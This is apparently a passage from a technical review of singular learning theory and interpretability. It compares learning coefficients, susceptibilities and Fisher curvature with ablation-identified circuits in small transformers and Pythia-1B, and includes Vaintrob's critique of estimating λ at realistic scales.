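One experiment targeted the induction circuit in the model with 3 million parameters. The researchers took the tokens with strongly negative scores on the induction pattern, which mostly occur in repeated sequences, and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four new models for each setting. Induction heads almost never formed when the multiplier was 0. They formed earlier than normal when it was 2 or 4, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads instead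 of the usual one or two.

The result matches the prediction but is not surprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Finding repeated pairs of tokens with a simple search and reweighting them might work just as well.

A harder test used small transformers trained to recognize correctly nested strings of brackets. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. A model that only counts accepts the left-out strings, so testing on them shows which rule it learned.

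*Patterning* relies here on the idea that a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with lower λ when losses are equal. The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for examples that should raise λ for one rule more than for the other. They then added similar examples to the training data and trained 100 models on each version of the data. Both rules gave the same answer on all the added examples.

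| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Adding these strings raised λ for models that check nesting and hardly changed it for models that count. All 100 new models learned to count. The "almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind, and the researchers expected them to raise λ for models that count. More of the new models did learn to check nesting, but λ fell for both kinds of model, and it fell more for those that check nesting.

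*Patterning* suggests that the changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility tracks the average excess of the original loss, while the researchers measured λ with the loss on the new data. The average excess and λ can move in opposite directions. If we count an example more heavily, and that example constrains some direction in weight space, the curvature in that direction increases and the estimate of λ rises. But the weights fluctuate less, so the average excess of the original loss falls and the susceptibility is negative.

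## Does the geometry agree with mechanisms found by other methods?

Interpretability researchers often try to explain how a network performs a task by looking for a circuit, which is a set of components and an account of what each one computes and passes on. They test the account by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or an average value and measuring how much the predictions change.

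The more a component contributes to a computation, the more the output depends on its weights. So the components whose ablation changes the predictions most should also be the ones where moving the weights raises the loss fastest.

### A learning coefficient for one component

The local learning coefficient λ describes all the weights together. The coefficient λ_C of one component C is defined the same way, but with every weight outside C fixed at its trained value. Researchers estimate it by running SGLD on C's weights alone.

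These coefficients don't add up to the coefficient of the whole model. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², where u and v are weights in different heads, each head has a coefficient of ½, and the two heads together also have a coefficient of ½.

The coefficient λ_C also captures only one sense of "tightly constrained". It rises when the loss constrains more directions but stays the same when the loss constrains the same directions more strongly, because the size of the curvature does not affect the exponent. The prediction could therefore hold for steepness and fail for λ_C.

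### Stages of training

The first comparisons with known mechanisms used very small transformers. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ for the whole model throughout training, for two transformers. One was the two-layer language model with 3 million parameters that Baker and colleagues later used for susceptibilities. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned regression from examples in its input. Each input listed pairs of x and y that followed a random linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict y for a new x.

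They divided training wherever the curve of λ briefly levelled off, which gave five stages in the language model. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short sequences. It formed heads that attend to the previous token in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them. Other training seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries.

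The idea of stages comes from the formula nL_n + λ log n, which a Bayesian learner minimises. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 60 but a mean loss lower by 0.01. The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 55,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate one. Ordinary training has a fixed dataset and a growing number of steps, so Hoogland and colleagues use the formula only as an analogy.

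The word "drives" in their title is too strong, because the experiment shows only that λ and the model change at the same time. They also looked for matching changes after drawing the boundaries. A model changes in some way during most of its training, so predicting the changes in advance would have been stronger evidence.

### Sorting attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured λ_C for each of the same language model's 16 heads. They had already sorted the heads into four types. Some attend to the previous token, some attend to the current token, and some do induction. They called the rest multigram heads because ablating them mostly hurts the prediction of common token sequences, including sequences with gaps.

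The curves of λ_C over training started out similar and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the four types. The final values alone would not have been enough to cluster the heads confidently.

In the second layer, the heads that memorised more multigrams ended with higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction. This is consistent with interpreting λ as a description length. A head with a low coefficient can still be important, since the induction heads give the model much of its ability to use earlier text.

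The researchers then measured the loss on different data. The model's two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but on computer code one head's coefficient was clearly higher. This suggested that this head specialises in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters. For the other induction head, the worst-affected examples looked less like code. The ablation check relies on reading selected examples, so it is weaker evidence than a measured difference.

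Wang and colleagues' most interesting result was a previously undescribed circuit. They measured the coefficients on text generated by a one-layer transformer. This text contains only the simpler multigrams. From the third stage on, the coefficients fell relative to those for ordinary text, and the drop was sharp in the first layer's multigram heads. Ablation had shown that these heads help with multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads were losing the ability to predict simple multigrams and starting to supply information to the second layer.

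They tested this on sentences with brackets, using a second-layer head that matches the brackets. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to that head. This replacement began to raise the loss for nested brackets at about the point in training they had predicted, but had little effect for unnested brackets by the end of training. A separate measure of how strongly one head reads another's output also rose between the two groups of heads.

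Here the coefficient was useful for choosing where to look, and an intervention supported the resulting guess. But the evidence comes from one small architecture and one research group. Wang and colleagues also say they have reason to trust the order of their estimates but can't guarantee the values.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues made the first such comparison in a pretrained language model of realistic size. They gave Pythia-1B the task of predicting closing brackets in nested strings with four kinds of bracket. An exact algorithm for this task keeps a list, called a stack, of the brackets still open, and closes the most recent one first. They therefore knew the correct value of every intermediate quantity.

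The model does the task only moderately well, getting 59.5% of closing brackets right at the end of training. In most of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which the rules usually also allow at that point. If we compare only the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one perceptron layer, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues identified the circuit without using geometry. They ablated each component, then restored components to a damaged model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct bracket. Attention patterns and further interventions gave 26 components a role in one of five stages:

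| Stage | Components (layers numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | All eight heads and the perceptron layer in layer 0 |
| Update the stack | Perceptron layers 1 to 5 and three heads |
| Read which type must close next | Five heads in layers 7 to 14 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | Perceptron layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | Perceptron layers 13 to 15 |

They then took the outputs of the components that write the stack and removed the directions that encode it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that the model uses the stack information and does not merely contain it.

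They measured how far each component's weights could move before the predictions changed, using the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures of the change in predictions along every direction in the component's weights. They calculated it for all 144 components at all 154 saved points in training and compared it with how much the predictions changed when they set each component's output to zero.

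### Where the two agree

At the end of training, an estimate of λ_C ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16. The comparison needs only ablations and estimates of λ_C, so the drop is not explained by the fact that Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for natural text.

They also tested whether the two measures change at the same points in training. The median rank correlation between the raw curves was 0.59. Two quantities can both drift over training for unrelated reasons, so the researchers removed what the loss, the size of the weights and the training step could predict. The correlation fell to 0.15. With the same corrections, the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51. It was positive for 97% of components, and an independent set of strings gave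 similar results.

Much of the 0.51 reflects a trend shared across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect of all components, they got 0.50, almost the same as with the component's own effect. But the median is smoother than any single curve, which gives it an advantage. A fairer comparison, pairing each trace with the ablation effect of a different component chosen at random, gave 0.26. The trace therefore contains some information about its particular component, but not enough to identify it reliably.

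A component's Fisher trace depends on the input the component receives and on how later layers use its output, so the trace can change even when the component's own weights stay the same. Ji and colleagues attributed 44% of the changes in trace to later layers, 35% to earlier layers and 21% to the component's own weights. This helps explain why the traces of different components rise and fall together.

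Two other measures were more specific. The first, the gain Fisher, measures how fast the predictions change when we slightly scale a component's output. The second is the soft count of constrained directions from the quadratic formula for λ̂, evaluated at high nβ/γ. The table gives median partial rank correlations between changes at neighbouring checkpoints.

| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect |
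|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The gain Fisher and ablation agree closely (0.97) because both involve scaling the component's output. Ablation scales it to zero, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of a tiny step in the same direction. The result shows that a small step predicts the effect of full removal well, but not that the overall shape of the low-loss region predicts a component's role. After controlling for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no association with ablation (0.07 for changes), so nearly all of its agreement with ablation comes from information that one direction in weight space already provides.

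### Where agreement fails

The count of constrained directions is the closest of the three measures to λ_C, but it barely correlated with changes in ablation effect for the components that matter most here, the 26 inside the circuit. The correlation was 0.09 for those components and 0.47 for the 118 outside the circuit.

Ji and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how steeply the loss rises along the directions it constrains from how many such directions there are. Suppose the loss constrains three directions in a head, each with curvature 100, and later layers come to rely on the head twice as much. Each curvature rises to 400, so the trace quadruples from 300 to 1,200, but the soft count with a threshold of 1 rises only from 1.49 to 1.50. On their account, a circuit component becomes more important mostly by having a larger effect along directions that the loss already constrains,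 a kind of change that the learning coefficient leaves out.

Single-component geometry also fails when components are redundant. The eight heads in layer 0 can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the single removals. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71 for changes) but not the effect of removing them together (0.03). Single-component geometry would therefore underestimate the group's importance, as would ablating one head at a time.

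Measuring components in pairs recovers a little of this. Ji and colleagues calculated how strongly scaling one component's output changes the response to scaling another's. They compared this interaction with the effect of ablating both components beyond what a linearised version of the network predicts. For 43 pairs in the circuit, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

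### Did the theory add anything to curvature?

Inside the region that preserves predictions, the non-quadratic part of the loss hardly changed Ji and colleagues' estimates. Its leading term, the quartic part, was a poor guide to a component's role. After controlling for the Fisher trace, components with a larger quartic part had slightly smaller ablation effects (−0.24 for levels, −0.07 for changes). These results give little evidence that singular learning theory adds to what curvature shows about a component's role.

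The quartic part did correlate (0.50) with the SGLD estimates from chains that had left the region. Those estimates also correlated (0.46) with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket is, which none of the local measures did. So the estimates from these chains may reflect something real about learning, but Ji and colleagues think it is a trend common to the whole model, which would not help to locate a circuit.

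Their mathematical argument supports the same conclusion. They prove that λ_C equals half the number of independent ways a component's weights can change the network's responses, provided this number is the same at all nearby weight settings. Under that condition, this number can be computed from first derivatives of the responses alone, and the singular cases that motivate the theory do not arise.

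In this test, the agreement between geometry and mechanism came from ordinary curvature, which researchers already use to judge how important parameters are. The study covers one model and one artificial task and measures distance in fixed units of weight size, so it does not rule out a larger role for singular structure elsewhere.

### Programs as points in a landscape

The theoretical case for singular structure is clearest for programs. "Programs as Singularities" (2025), by Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani, studies Turing machines, simple computers that follow a table of rules. According to Snikkers and colleagues, it argues that the structure of a learned program affects the geometry of the loss around it. A table of rules is discrete, so it can't be varied gradually. Murfet and Troiani therefore replace each entry with probabilities, as if the machine sometimes misread its rules. Each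 program then becomes a point in a continuous space, with faulty versions of it nearby.

Two programs that both answer perfectly when their rules make no errors can still have different values of λ because of their structure. Suppose each program has two rules, with error probabilities u and v, and the loss is the square of the probability of a wrong answer. In the first program, either error spoils the answer, so the loss is about (u + v)². Since u and v can't be negative, the region with loss below ε is a triangle with area ε/2, and λ is 1. In the second program, each rule can correct for the other, so the answer is wrong only if both fail. The loss is then u²v², and λ is ½.

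The Hessian of the second program is zero, as it would be if neither rule had any effect. Snikkers and colleagues give a minimal example of this kind, in which susceptibilities reveal a structure that the Hessian does not show.

They also prove a theorem about symmetry. Their task treats the letters A and B the same way as the digits 0 and 1. Some machines have rules that stay the same if we swap letters with digits and relabel the states to match. For these machines, the matrix of susceptibilities also stays the same after the matching swap of rows and columns, as long as the test strings and the distribution over errors have the same symmetry. In their experiments, swapping the symbols of any machine moved it to a mirror-image position on a plot of the matrices.

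This theorem is a useful check on the method but provides little evidence about susceptibilities in particular. A table of ablation effects would have the same symmetry, because relabelling a machine relabels everything we measure about it. Both theorems also show how a known structure produces a pattern in the measurements. To interpret an unknown network, we need to infer the structure from the pattern, and different structures might produce the same pattern.

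### Finding better units

The comparisons in transformers treat heads and layers as the components, but a computation may be spread across several heads, or one head may contribute to several computations. In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq, Jake Mendel and colleagues proposed finding better units by using the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing its output. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, we can shift weight from one to the other in the next layer and the output stays the same, so it makes little sense to interpret their weights separately. A description that removes this freedom should be closer to what the network computes.

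The Local Interaction Basis is a method for finding directions in each layer's activations that affect the output and interact with few directions in the next layer. In networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, these directions interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis. The method has not yet given a substantial improvement in language models, where researchers most need better units of analysis.

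### Do singularities matter at realistic scales?

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that even when a model is singular, its exact singularities may not determine what we measure. He accepts that the size of the low-loss region governs how well a Bayesian model generalises, and that λ̂ measures this size at a chosen tolerance. But he objects to treating λ̂ as an estimate of λ, which describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

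His example is a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The model f must learn to output zero for every input x, where x follows a normal distribution. We can write f as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials of increasing degree. With suitable scaling, the loss is the sum of c_k², where c_k is the coefficient of the k-th polynomial.

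For this network, c_k² falls roughly exponentially with √k. A curve affects a Bayesian learner only if n·c_k² is not tiny, so the number of curves that matter grows like the square of log n. Going from a million examples to a trillion would only quadruple that number. Each curve adds at most about ½ to λ̂, so λ̂ also grows slowly. Vaintrob's sampling experiment was consistent with this growth, though he warns that such sampling is unreliable.

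He originally gave λ as 64 and concluded that λ̂ would reach it only with an astronomical amount of data. In the replies to *Learning zero*, a commenter pointed out that the true value is much lower, and Watanabe told Vaintrob the same by email. We can see why by limiting the input weights b to a small range. The network's output then depends almost entirely on the first few odd powers of x. Keeping K of these powers near zero takes only K constraints on the output weights. Choosing the range so that all higher powers are negligible gives, for h hidden units,

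λ ≤ (h + K² + K)/(4K + 2).

For h = 128, the best choice is K = 11, and λ is at most about 5.7.

Vaintrob concedes the error but thinks his main point still holds. For this network, though, the corrected argument no longer shows that the limit is out of reach. λ̂ needs about 11 curves instead of 128 to reach 5.7, which divides the logarithm of the minimum dataset size by about 3.4. If the original argument required 10²⁴ examples, for instance, the corrected one would require only about 10⁷. The argument still works for wide networks. If the true λ is close to the bound, a network with a million hidden units would need about 10⁶⁷ examples on the same assumption.

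The commenter also pointed out that the argument depends on λ growing with the network's width. In a two-layer linear network that learns the zero function, the loss is proportional to (a₁b₁ + … + a_h b_h)², so λ is ½ at any width. Vaintrob agrees that linear networks are an exception, and he also exempts some highly symmetric tasks and models with only about 20 parameters. Defenders of singular learning theory reply more generally that formulas derived for large n often work well at moderate n, and that experiments must show where they do.

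One such experiment shows the effect in a model that isn't singular. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 points. Theory gives λ as half the number of coefficients, but his estimates were lower, and lowest when x stayed between −0.5 and 0.5. The narrow range probably lowers the estimates because x²⁰ is below 0.000001 there, so its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss at any practical tolerance. At the highest degrees, 500 points are also too few to determine every coefficient. Lakkapragada suggests instead that the narrow range makes the model singular, but it can't, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.

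The objection affects explanations that attribute the results to exact singularities. It does not affect the loss kernel, the Bayesian influence function or susceptibilities as measurements, because researchers compute them at a chosen β and γ and never take the limit. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob asks for which problems and at which scales a singular approximation describes learning well. If λ̂ levelled off over a wide range of nβ, that would be evidence for such an approximation, but in Pythia-1B it kept rising.
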